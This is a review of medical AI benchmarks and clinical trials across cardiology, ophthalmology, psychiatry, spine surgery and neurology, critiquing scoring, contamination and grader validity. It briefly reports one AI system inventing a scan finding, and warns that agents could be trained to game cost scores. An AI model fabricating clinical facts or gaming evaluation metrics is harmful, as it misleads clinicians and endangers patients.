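*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, July 2026) is designed to cover the whole course of care, with 2,263 items made from records at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Its 13 tasks have 149 to 215 items each. Sixteen cardiologists wrote the items, reference answers and key points. Two senior cardiologists then reviewed everything and settled disagreements by discussion.

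The tasks separately test skills that an exam question would usually combine. In one, the model is given a series of observations of a patient who is getting worse, before anyone has recognised an emergency. In another, the emergency is known and the model has to set out what to do and in what order. In a third, the model has to calculate a named risk score without a calculator, using facts that are mixed with irrelevant ones. One such score is CHA2DS2-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with a common irregular heartbeat.

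Seven models answered every item once. GPT-5.4 came first with an average of 62.6 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 60.0 and Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model, with 59.7. Grok 4.3 came last with 53.2. Scores varied far more between tasks than between models.

Except in ethics, each score combines an overall judgement of the answer with key-point recall. Li and colleagues describe a formula that weights key-point recall more heavily. However, their emergency management figures, 86.80 for overall judgement and 34.75 for recall, produce the published score of 60.78 only if the two are weighted equally. For the other tasks, the table's figures for both parts are calculated by assuming equal weights. All figures are averages over the seven models.

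| Task | Overall judgement | Key-point recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising test reports | 95 | 78 | 86.4 |
| Adjusting long-term medicines | 86 | 64 | 75.0 |
| Writing the admission record | 86 | 63 | 74.7 |
| Lifestyle advice and follow-up | 86 | 54 | 70.2 |
| Calculating a risk score | 81 | 56 | 68.8 |
| Noticing an emergency early | 84 | 44 | 63.9 |
| Talking to patients | 88 | 36 | 62.1 |
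| Managing an emergency | 87 | 35 | 60.8 |
| Diagnosis and treatment planning (two tasks, averaged) | 82 | 39 | 60.5 |
| Reading heart scans | 45 | 46 | 45.2 |
| Ethics | – | – | 17.3 |
| Reading electrocardiograms | 18 | 16 | 17.3 |

The gap between the overall judgement and recall is largest for talking to patients, at 52.71 points, and nearly as large for emergency management. On the text tasks, the overall judgement ranges from about 81 to 95 and recall from 35 to 78, so the overall judgement does little to separate complete answers from incomplete ones.

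Li and colleagues conclude that models often recognise an emergency and propose a sensible plan, but leave out steps such as monitoring, drugs to avoid or when to call for help. Those omissions could be fatal. Low recall can also mean that the lists of key points are too long or the matching too strict. The cardiologists aimed for sufficient reference answers rather than exhaustive ones, so the low recall is more likely to reflect real omissions. But no cardiologists took the test, so it's unclear how many key points a good doctor would write down. The paper also doesn't name the automatic grader or report how well it agreed with doctors. Li and colleagues suggest labelling each key point by the harm its omission could do, which would make the recall figures much easier to interpret.

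The two measures agree on images, because an answer that names the wrong heart rhythm fails on both. The best model scored only 20.15 on electrocardiograms, and the top two were 0.06 points apart. This low score is believable, both because the measures agree and because Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which general models did much worse than software made for electrocardiograms.

#### Seven models at the level of guessing

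The ethics task has 215 questions with five options each. The models averaged 17.34%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Individual models scored between 15.35% (33 correct answers) and 20.47% (44 correct answers).

None of the seven models clearly beat guessing, which needs explaining, because a model that could rule out one wrong option per question would score 25%. The scores don't show that the models were worse than chance, however. For a single model that scores 17.3% on 215 questions, the 95% interval is 13% to 23%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing, and testing seven models on the same questions adds little evidence.

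Models usually do well on ethics questions, sometimes because the answer options contain clues. In an experiment in *PersianMedQA* (2025), models received the four options without the question and still reached 46.8% accuracy on ethics, because phrases such as "informed consent" gave the answer away. The cardiologists who wrote CardioBench's wrong options tried to make them plausible, which should remove some of these clues but is unlikely to have left seven capable models with no useful information.

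A fault in the answer key or the scoring script is therefore the most likely explanation. If someone shuffled the options without updating the key, a perfect model would score about 20%. Very ambiguous questions could also lower the scores, but it would be a coincidence for all seven models to end up so close to chance.

The models' individual answers would probably show whether the answer key is faulty, because the models would agree with one another but not with a faulty key. Three cardiologists who haven't seen the key could also check it by answering 40 of the questions in an afternoon.

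An earlier benchmark from the same laboratory, *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025), has a similar oddity. Models averaged 18.4 out of 100 on safety and ethics, but about 58–60 on knowledge, writing and reasoning. Agents built on the same models, with the ability to plan in several steps and use tools, averaged 73.4 on safety and ethics. Ding and colleagues describe the tasks as the same, but their list of datasets includes two safety tests just for agents. If the tasks were the same, much of the plain models' low score may be due to how they were given the questions or how the software marked their answers.

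Li and colleagues list a faulty answer key among the possible causes of the low ethics score and call for an audit of every question, but they still conclude that the leading model has "severe limitations" in ethics. That score also distorts their summary, which ranks communication and ethics as the weakest of three areas. The area's average of 39.7 combines 62.1 for communication and 17.3 for ethics. Until someone has audited the key, anyone who uses CardioBench should leave the ethics task out of the total.

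### Ophthalmology: old questions or new ones

Two ophthalmology benchmarks appeared in 2025. One team filtered existing question sets, and the other wrote new questions organized around the stages of a patient's care.

#### BELO

*BEnchmarking LLMs for Ophthalmology (BELO) for Ophthalmological Knowledge and Reasoning* (Srinivasan, Ai and colleagues, 2025) uses 900 questions from five sources. Of these, 572 came from MedMCQA, 260 from a training course for eye doctors, and 68 from three other sources.

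In a test on MedMCQA, which labels each question's subject, a keyword search for eye questions found 72% of those labelled as ophthalmology, and a trained classifier found 94%. However, about half of the questions each method selected had a different label. Only about 4% of MedMCQA is ophthalmology, so wrongly selecting even 3–4% of the rest produces about as many false matches as true ones.

After reading the first 900 questions drawn, the team replaced 510 because they were duplicates or not about eyes. At most 68 of these can have come from the three smaller sources, so at least 442 came from the course or from MedMCQA's ophthalmology section. A subject label therefore doesn't guarantee a usable question.

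Thirteen ophthalmologists took part in the checking, though not all of them saw every question. One ophthalmologist, two optometrists and six research staff screened the full set. Ten ophthalmologists then improved the 132 items with missing or poor explanations, and three senior colleagues reviewed the result. The other 768 items passed the screening and were included unchanged.

On BELO (*BEnchmarking LLMs in Ophthalmology*), a benchmark from NUS and Yale, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.2%, DeepSeek-R1 87.6% and GPT-4o 83.1%. GPT-5 has since reached 90.4% on the public leaderboard. More than half of BELO's questions come from MedMCQA, which has been public since 2022, so models may have trained on them, although Srinivasan and colleagues call BELO a held-out set for testing only.

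BELO also requires each model to explain its answer, and software compares the explanation with the ophthalmologists' version. These similarity scores again tracked accuracy poorly. MedGemma answered only 55.0% of the questions correctly, but its BERTScore of 71.1 was almost the same as o1's 71.2. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but its explanations had less word overlap with the reference explanations (ROUGE-L) than GPT-4o's.

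Srinivasan and colleagues take the low similarity scores as a sign of limited reasoning, but two ophthalmologists in their study gave explanations from three models average ratings between 4.59 and 4.92 out of 5. These ratings show that an explanation can satisfy an ophthalmologist while sharing few words with the reference. They covered only 50 questions that all three models had answered correctly, which made high ratings more likely, so they don't show that the models reason well in general.

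#### OphthBench

*OphthBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 591 questions for Chinese ophthalmology practice, written using Chinese exams, textbooks and real cases. Its nine tasks follow the work of an eye hospital through education, triage, diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. In triage, for example, the model has to send a patient to the right department, and the right department depends on how Chinese hospitals divide their work. Some questions have one correct option, some have several, and others need a free-text answer.

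The paper reports that three ophthalmologists were involved, but also describes three junior ophthalmologists and a senior reviewer. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers to the free-text questions, and the ophthalmologists corrected them. GPT-4o was also one of the 39 models tested, so it may have benefited from references in its own style.

For each task, the team set the best result among the 39 models to 90 and scaled the others to match, so the published scores are not percentages of correct answers. If the best model scored only 60% on a task, its published score would still be 90. The top total of 87.1, for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, therefore means that the model was near the best on most tasks, but it doesn't measure how many patients the model would have served well.

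The paper lists scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, for 34 of the models. With ordinary prompts, the correlation between these scores and the OphthBench totals works out to 0.88. Zhou and colleagues take this link with general ability as support for their benchmark, and a complete lack of correlation would be worrying. But if a general test already predicts most of the ranking, the specialty test adds little for someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

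OphthBench adds more information when models have similar general ability. Eight models scored between 67 and 73 on MMLU. On OphthBench, the four from Chinese developers averaged 71.0 and the other four averaged 57.3, with no overlap between the groups. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap more to differences between medical systems than to the small share of Chinese text in the foreign models' training data. Either could explain it, since the questions are in Chinese and follow Chinese practice. Translating the questions into English and retesting the same models would help to separate the two explanations.

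Two models with additional medical training scored lower than the general models they were built on. HuatuoGPT2-7B scored 34.9, compared with 50.1 for Baichuan2-7B, and the newer HuatuoGPT-o1-7B scored 71.2, compared with 75.0 for its base model. More elaborate prompts improved most results, but Moonshot's score for treatment fell from 75.5 to 49.8.

OphthBench also casts doubt on one of BELO's results. On BELO, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.6%, well behind the small model Llama 3 8B with 74.1%. On OphthBench, Gemini scored 76.3 and the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B only 50.7. BELO requires answers in a strict data format, so Gemini may have lost points for formatting.

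Neither BELO nor OphthBench includes images, although much of an ophthalmologist's work consists of looking at the eye and at images of it. A model that scores well on them knows about retinal disease but may not be able to recognise it in a scan. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?* (2026) tests models on one type of image, optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Its tasks progress from seeing what is in the scan, through medical knowledge, to clinical reasoning.

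### Psychiatry: waiting until there is enough evidence

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a benchmark based on how psychiatrists usually learn about a patient in stages. It contains 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each note has three to five sections, always in this order: symptoms at admission, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant illnesses.

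One note begins with a woman of about 50 who is agitated, seems to be hallucinating and believes that people want to harm her. Schizophrenia, mania, a drug or a physical illness could all explain this. The next section adds that she has a psychiatric history and became ill after stopping her treatment. A model that names a disorder after the first section may be right, but that section doesn't contain enough evidence to support a diagnosis.

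After each section, the model can diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. If it asks, it receives the next section, and a diagnosis ends the case. GPT-5.4 labels each reply for whether it commits to a diagnosis and whether it asks for something specific. A fixed rule then converts these two labels into one of the three actions.

#### How far the psychiatrists agreed

To set the reference answers in Presacan and colleagues' study, two psychiatrists read each anonymised note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis, which one, and from which section onward. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about the diagnosis or whether the note was sufficient. The researchers didn't use the hospital's own diagnoses, because the hospital's doctors had met the patients.

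| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does the note contain enough information? | 90.4% (kappa 0.593) |
| Which section is the earliest that supports a diagnosis? | 94.1% |
| What is the exact diagnosis? | 79.9% |
| Which category does the diagnosis belong to? | 81.0% |
| Which broad group of disorders does it belong to? | 89.5% |

For the question about sufficient information, Presacan and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa. AC1 gives 0.874 because it makes a smaller allowance for chance when most answers fall into one category. Here it assumes about 24% agreement by chance, while kappa assumes about 76%. Kappa's lower score is more relevant to this benchmark, which is meant to test the ability to recognise notes with insufficient information. Both psychiatrists found the information insufficient in 9% of notes and disagreed about another 10%, so when at least one judged a note insufficient,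 the other agreed less than half the time.

Agreement on the diagnosis also varied by disorder, with 92.4% for moderate recurrent depression but 36.7% for an unspecified short-lived psychosis. Presacan and colleagues therefore treat diagnostic accuracy as a secondary result and focus on when the model commits to a diagnosis.

#### Diagnosing too early or not at all

In one experiment, nine models received complete notes and permission to abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient for a diagnosis, and Gemma 3 27B did so in over 90% of these cases. Mistral 3.1 24B abstained more often, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the notes that did support a diagnosis. A strength of the design is that it counts both unsupported diagnoses and unnecessary abstentions.

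Only about 94 of the test's notes (9%) are insufficient, so a rate of 60% measured on them has a margin of error of about 10 points. The team started with more than 100,000 notes, kept those that mentioned both a psychiatric and a psychological examination, sorted them by length and took the first 1,100. This probably favoured unusually full records.

In the experiments that gave the models one section at a time, they often diagnosed before the psychiatrists would have. After the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of the cases in which it should have, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. The instructions for this experiment told the model to provide a diagnosis and its code at every step, adding only that more information might follow, so a model that diagnosed immediately was following them. Presacan and colleagues nonetheless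 call these instructions neutral.

Instructions that let the model ask questions or abstain are a fairer test. With these instructions, models made far fewer early diagnoses but then missed many diagnoses altogether. A clinic could therefore change the errors a model makes by rewording its instructions, without improving how well the model judges the evidence.

Diagnoses made at the right time were more accurate than early ones. Part of the difference may come from the patients, since the two groups contained different cases. Comparing the same notes in different formats avoids this problem, and the models were still less accurate when they received the sections one by one.

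The psychiatrists judged when the evidence was sufficient after reading the whole note. Presacan and colleagues point out that this probably led them to set that point too early, so the benchmark is lenient, and the diagnoses it scores as premature probably are. Safe-Psych is also strict in one way, because a model that commits to a diagnosis never sees the next section, whereas psychiatrists in an emergency often act on a working diagnosis and change it later.

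*MentalBench* (2026) uses 24,750 invented patients instead of real ones. Software generated them from the official diagnostic criteria for 23 disorders, which psychiatrists had turned into a set of linked rules. A team can generate as many incomplete cases as it wants this way, and the correct answer follows from the rules. However, the invented patients fit the rules, which real patients often don't. A department could use MentalBench to check whether a model knows the criteria, and Safe-Psych to see how it handles a real note.

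### Spine surgery: finding the right vertebra

A spine surgeon needs to know which disc has slipped, and often has to combine X-rays, CT and MRI to find out. *SpineBench* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test this skill with 487 multiple-choice questions and 87 tasks in which the model writes a full report, from the findings on the scans to the plan for surgery and aftercare. The questions come from textbooks (203), hospital records (163), case reports (101) and a few other sources. Seventeen orthopaedic surgeons in three groups checked the items, corrected errors and removed 26 of the original 600.

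The table shows six of the 14 models tested. The totals weight each part by its number of items, as the paper's formula requires.

| Model | Text questions (294) | Image questions (193) | Reports (87) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4% | 88.6% | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| SpineGPT | 89.5% | 84.5% | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 80.0% | 91.6 | 85.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 85.7% | 81.4% | 79.2 | 83.3 |
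| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 81.7% | 64.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.5% | 74.1% | 54.5 | 71.9 |

SpineGPT is the team's own model, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scores about 16 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when both totals are calculated with the paper's formula. The published totals, 87.4 and 64.7, show a gain of almost 23 points because the one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't fit the formula and is too low. MedGemma's published total is also too low, by about 4 points. The other 12 totals are correct.

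Even 16 points probably overstates how much SpineGPT learned about spines. The team drew the test from the same collection of more than 450,000 items that they used for training. A language model had written several questions from each textbook passage, so a test question could easily have a closely related one in the training data. The paper describes no step to keep questions about the same passage or patient from appearing in both sets. It says the hospital questions are free of leakage because the records are private, but privacy only keeps those records out of the training data for other companies' models.

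Two of the tested models also generated questions for the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated those from textbooks and similar sources, and GLM-4.5V generated those based on hospital records. Gemini came first overall, and GLM-4.5V had the highest total score among the openly available models other than SpineGPT. Both might have done well anyway, but a model has an advantage on questions it generated.

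#### Uneven agreement between grader and surgeons

An automatic grader compares each report with a reference report and rates it from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including the accuracy of the diagnosis, the clarity of the advice to the patient and the feasibility of the operation. To check the grader, experts scored a sample of reports without seeing its ratings. The correlation between their scores and the grader's ranged from 0.382 to 0.949 across the ten qualities, and was above 0.7 for most.

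Zhao, Dong and colleagues conclude that the grader is a reliable substitute for experts, which may be true for the qualities with correlations near the top of the range. For the quality with a correlation of 0.382, the grader's ratings account for only about 15% of the variation in the experts' scores, so they are a poor guide to what surgeons would think. A team that reuses the grader should check the correlation for each quality it cares about and have a surgeon rate those with the weakest correlations.

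The report score also hides errors about the level of the spine. Suppose a report is excellent except that it names the wrong vertebra, so the grader gives it 2 out of 5 for the imaging findings and the diagnosis and 5 for everything else. The report would score 76 out of 100, well above GPT-4o's average, though a surgeon who followed it would operate in the wrong place. The published results don't separately show how often the models named the right level. The paper's conclusion that models are weak at identifying the level is plausible, but a pass-or-fail check of the level in each report would be much better evidence.

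GPT-5 scored 7 points lower on the image questions than on the text questions, while Gemini did equally well on both. These results don't show that models have trouble with images themselves, because the two sets contained different questions and the image questions may be harder.

The mix of diseases is more typical of a difficult exam than of an ordinary clinic. Tumours and infections account for 96 of the 487 questions, while only nine cover wear and tear of the neck, a very common problem. With so few questions, one mistake changes a model's score in that category by 11 percentage points.

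### The five benchmarks compared

None of the five teams had specialists take the test under the same conditions as the models. Readers can therefore use the published scores to compare the models with each other, but not with cardiologists, ophthalmologists, psychiatrists or spine surgeons.

| Benchmark | Source | Format | Size | Reviewers | Scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
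| CardioBench | Records from one hospital in Shanghai | Free text, some with images, and five-option ethics questions | 2,263 items | 16 cardiologists and two senior reviewers | Key points and overall judgement; correct letters for ethics | Ethics key probably faulty, and no reported check of the grader |
| BELO | Five existing question sets | Multiple choice with an explanation | 900 questions | 13 ophthalmologists, two optometrists and research staff | Correct letters; text similarity for explanations | Mostly public exam questions, without images |
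| OphthBench | Chinese exams, textbooks and cases | Multiple choice and free text | 591 questions | Three or four ophthalmologists | Correct options and an automatic grader, scaled to the best model | Ranking mostly follows general ability, and no images |
| Safe-Psych | Notes from one hospital in Romania | Notes revealed section by section | 1,048 notes | Two psychiatrists and a senior adjudicator | Whether the model diagnoses, asks or abstains at the right time | Few notes with too little information, and limited agreement on which they are |
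| SpineBench | Textbooks, case reports and records from 11 hospitals | Multiple choice and full reports | 487 questions and 87 reports | 17 orthopaedic surgeons | Correct letters; ten ratings per report from an automatic grader | Tested models wrote the questions, and the grader is unreliable for some ratings |

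## What a score allows one to claim about clinical use

If a model locates the damage correctly in 80% of the neurology team's 200 letters, the department can claim that this version of the model, with these instructions, did so on these letters. The department needs further evidence to claim that using the model would benefit the clinic's patients.

| Evidence | What the department would do | What it could then claim | Why the result might not carry over |
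|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone on stored cases | Score its answers to the 200 letters | It handles letters like these | The clinic's own letters have different patients, wording or gaps |
| The model on local records | Run it on every new letter for some months, without showing anyone the answers | It handles this clinic's letters | Neurologists may ignore good advice or accept bad advice |
| Doctors working with the model | Assign letters at random to neurologists with or without it | Neurologists sort letters better with it | Faster sorting achieves little if the scanner has no free slots |
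| Outcomes for patients | Compare delays, disability and deaths between the two groups | Patients benefit | A new version or a different hospital may give another result |

Most published specialty scores belong in the first row, as does OpenAI's comparison with doctors on HealthBench Professional.

### From stored cases to local records

A model's rank can change when the task is closer to working with real records. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three kinds of task in Chinese. The models scored 97.5–99.7% on 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. They earned 29–66% of the points on 852 scenarios that stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, and 18–45% on 365 real laboratory reports, where they had to identify the problem themselves.

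The same ten models did all three tasks, so differences between models can't explain the drop, although they could explain the one in the review of 39 benchmarks. The change from multiple choice to rubrics may explain part of the drop. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the scenarios but ninth on the laboratory reports. On the reports, the models earned an average of 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information but only 16% of the points for recommending what to do, which is the part a clinic would act on.

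A model can even make the opposite kind of mistake when it is given different records. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes two studies of GPT-4 and epilepsy by the same lead researcher. In the first, with 37 patients, GPT-4 recognised every case of epilepsy but also diagnosed it in 73% of the patients who didn't have it. In the second, with 597 emergency department patients, it found only 17.6% of the cases. A hospital that had read only the first study would have prepared for false alarms but not for missed diagnoses.

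Running the model silently on new letters is a low-risk way to find such problems, because neurologists keep working as usual and nobody acts on the answers. If the clinic receives 100 letters a week and 2% are urgent, it will receive about 26 urgent letters in three months. That is enough to detect a model that misses half of them, but too few to show that a model rarely misses any.

### How far the neurology studies go

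Gorenshtein and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies published up to the start of February 2026 and included 36. Thirteen were simulations or feasibility studies, 17 used existing clinical data, and six were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the test before collecting the data. None of the eight stroke studies was prospective. The reviewers rated all 36 at high risk of bias, mainly because the studies used patients from a single hospital, fewer than 100 cases, or invented data.

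Models did best on narrow tasks. In one study, GPT-3 identified stroke patients suitable for surgical clot removal with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on open-ended diagnosis was only 42–54%. Models also tended to favour treatment. In another study, in about one in ten stroke cases, GPT-4 too readily recommended a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause bleeding in the brain.

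Even most of the six prospective studies are far from patient care. One rated chatbots' answers to 30 questions about migraine. Another tested AI drafts of reports on nerve and muscle tests from 200 patients, and is the only randomised trial in the review's table. Doctors' reports scored 0.94 for quality with or without a draft, while the AI's unaided reports scored 0.70. The trial therefore shows no improvement over doctors working alone, although the review cites it as evidence that models improve results when they assist doctors.

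Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that clinical use will probably require systems that look up documents or combine several agents, partly because, they say, all six prospective studies used such designs. But their table shows that at least three of the six tested ordinary chatbots. One of the gains they attribute to retrieval comes from comparing 13 neurologists (55%) with a retrieval system (86%) on five cases, which can't show what retrieval added to the model.

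### Doctors and the public working with a model

A stronger trial in cardiology, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), used the stored records of 107 patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, and one without. Subspecialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted assessment for 50 patients and the unassisted one for 35, with 22 ties. Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important omissions appeared in 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

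The study is good evidence that general cardiologists write better assessments with AMIE. It doesn't show that patients do better, because nobody treated a patient on the basis of these assessments. In 6.5% of the assisted cases, the cardiologists also reported a fabrication that was probably clinically significant. When one of them questioned an invented scan finding, AMIE withdrew it, but a less experienced doctor might not have questioned it.

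The benefit also depends on who uses the model. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of strokes caused by blocked blood vessels, model support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists and from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they had less room to improve. A neurology department therefore can't assume that its consultants would gain as much as a general emergency team.

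Members of the public may gain much less from a model than its own score suggests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of people who used one of three models in medical scenarios with the same models' scores on matching MedQA questions. The model scored higher than its users in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several it scored above 80% while they scored below 20%.

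### An outcome trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helped patients themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without GPT-4o. As the officers typed their notes, the model read them and displayed green, yellow or red alerts with advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

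The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the model group and 9% of the others.

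The trial found no clear benefit, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require about 32,000 patients under the same assumptions.

Officers with the model also wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. This is weaker evidence of better care than it seems, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the notes. Good advice from the model may also have had little effect because officers often didn't follow it fully. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs with red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

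### General models or specialised tools?

The *Nature Medicine* study in which general models outperformed two tools made for clinicians came from NYU Langone Health in New York. Dennstädt reports in *Medicine*, an article for the technology site heise, that the researchers used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench tasks and 100 questions that doctors had put to the hospital's own GPT service. Twelve doctors rated the answers to those 100 questions from 1 to 4.

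| Model | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

None of these tests was specific to a specialty. Claude answered three more of the 500 MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence did, and the doctors' ratings showed no significant difference in safety. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models. If the raters gave each refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's.

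Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result. They used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and 149 doctors chose the better of two unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialty. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 points higher than its share of losses. The two shares were about equal for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points lower than its share of losses.

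In both studies, the real questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, which would give each tool an advantage on its own users' questions. But this can't fully explain why the studies disagreed, because they also disagreed on HealthBench questions. For those questions, the NYU team used AI graders, while Feng and colleagues again asked doctors to choose between two answers. The studies also used different model versions. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, while the NYU results, which appeared that same month, were for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

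Both studies have also drawn questions about conflicts of interest. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence accuses the NYU researchers of seeking access to its system for a competing product, while the study's leader stands by the team's disclosures. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation.

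In *A surprise in the AI world* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the oncologist Ido Wolf concludes from the NYU study that buyers should trust proven performance over a medical label. The advice is sound, but Wolf's claim that general models won on every measure overlooks the safety result. A buyer may infer that both general and medical tools belong on the shortlist. Neither study supports a choice for neurology, since Feng and colleagues had only about 21 questions per specialty and the NYU team had 100 for all of medicine. A tool's rank can also change with the task. OpenEvidence came first on laboratory reports and seventh on standard scenarios in the tests by Zhao, Yang and colleagues.

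### Testing agents by how they work

Agents can order tests and read the results before naming a diagnosis. Suppose two agents find that the 52-year-old teacher has a metastasis. One asks about past cancer and orders an urgent MRI of the whole spine. The other starts with nerve conduction studies, a brain scan and a lumbar puncture, and scans the spine three weeks later. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis would give both full marks.

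Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, propose scoring the whole sequence in three ways:

- Action appropriateness is whether the agent takes sensible steps at the right time. Nerve conduction studies are a poor first step for the teacher.
- Process safety is whether it avoids dangerous steps and completes the necessary checks. A lumbar puncture can make compression of the spinal cord worse.
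- Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, referrals and costs, such as the teacher's brain scan.

Good doctors often handle the same case differently, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want panels of experts to define a range of acceptable practice instead of one correct sequence. For the teacher, a panel might accept examining her before or after requesting the MRI, but reject any sequence that delays the scan. Such tests would be expensive because they need a realistic simulated hospital and a lot of experts' time. Developers could also train agents to exploit the scoring. For example, an agent that ordered almost nothing would do well on cost, so the three scores should stay separate.

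Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. The higher cost alone doesn't prove that the extra tests were wasteful, because some might have found real disease.

Supervised use with real patients can reveal problems that a simulation misses, but small studies provide little evidence about rare harm. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for preset safety reasons. Zero stops in 98 patients is still compatible with a true stop rate of nearly 4%. Results from one hospital also may not hold at another, and *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* warns of unexpected failures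 when agents move to a different clinical setting.

### Should trials replace benchmarks?

Some critics see little value in benchmarks. Gilles Frydman, who founded one of the first online patient communities, told Spichak that anything in medicine without a direct connection to patient care is a distraction or worse. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, sees too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. The Kenyan trial supports their concern, because the advice was mostly sound but did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

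The argument against trials is that they take too long when companies replace models every few months. The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call these results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what models can do. They also cite simulations suggesting that a trial of rare events such as deaths could need more than 100,000 patients.

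A neurology clinic would face the same difficulty. Suppose its neurologists now spot 70% of urgent letters on the day they arrive, and the department wants to know whether a model would raise this to 85%. A trial would need about 120 urgent letters in each group, or about 12,000 letters in total if 2% are urgent. At 100 letters a week, it would last more than two years.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* therefore argues that patients' outcomes should confirm other evidence rather than come first, and that a system that clearly improves the process of care hasn't failed just because it shows no short-term benefit. This is reasonable when the process has a well-established link to the outcome, as the time to an urgent scan does for a compressed spinal cord. It is much less convincing when the improvement is better notes. If any improvement in process could excuse a lack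 of benefit, a trial could not count against a system that improved notes but did nothing for patients.

Benchmarks and trials are more useful together than alone. A department can rerun its benchmark and local test on each new version within days and reject any version that does worse. A trial can compare care with and without the tool, and let the model change during the trial as it would in normal use. The result would then apply to the clinic's way of working rather than to one discontinued version.

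The evidence should also match the intended use. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that nobody necessarily expects reference material to affect outcomes. A tool for looking up drug doses needs proof that its answers are accurate, while one that decides which patients can wait needs evidence from patients.

### A checklist for reading a specialty score

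1. Did the model have to produce an answer or only choose one?
2. Were the cases public before the model's training data ended?
3. How many patients have the kind of disease you treat? With 20 cases, a score of 60% is compatible with a true score anywhere from 39% to 78%.
4. Who wrote the reference answers, and how often did they disagree?
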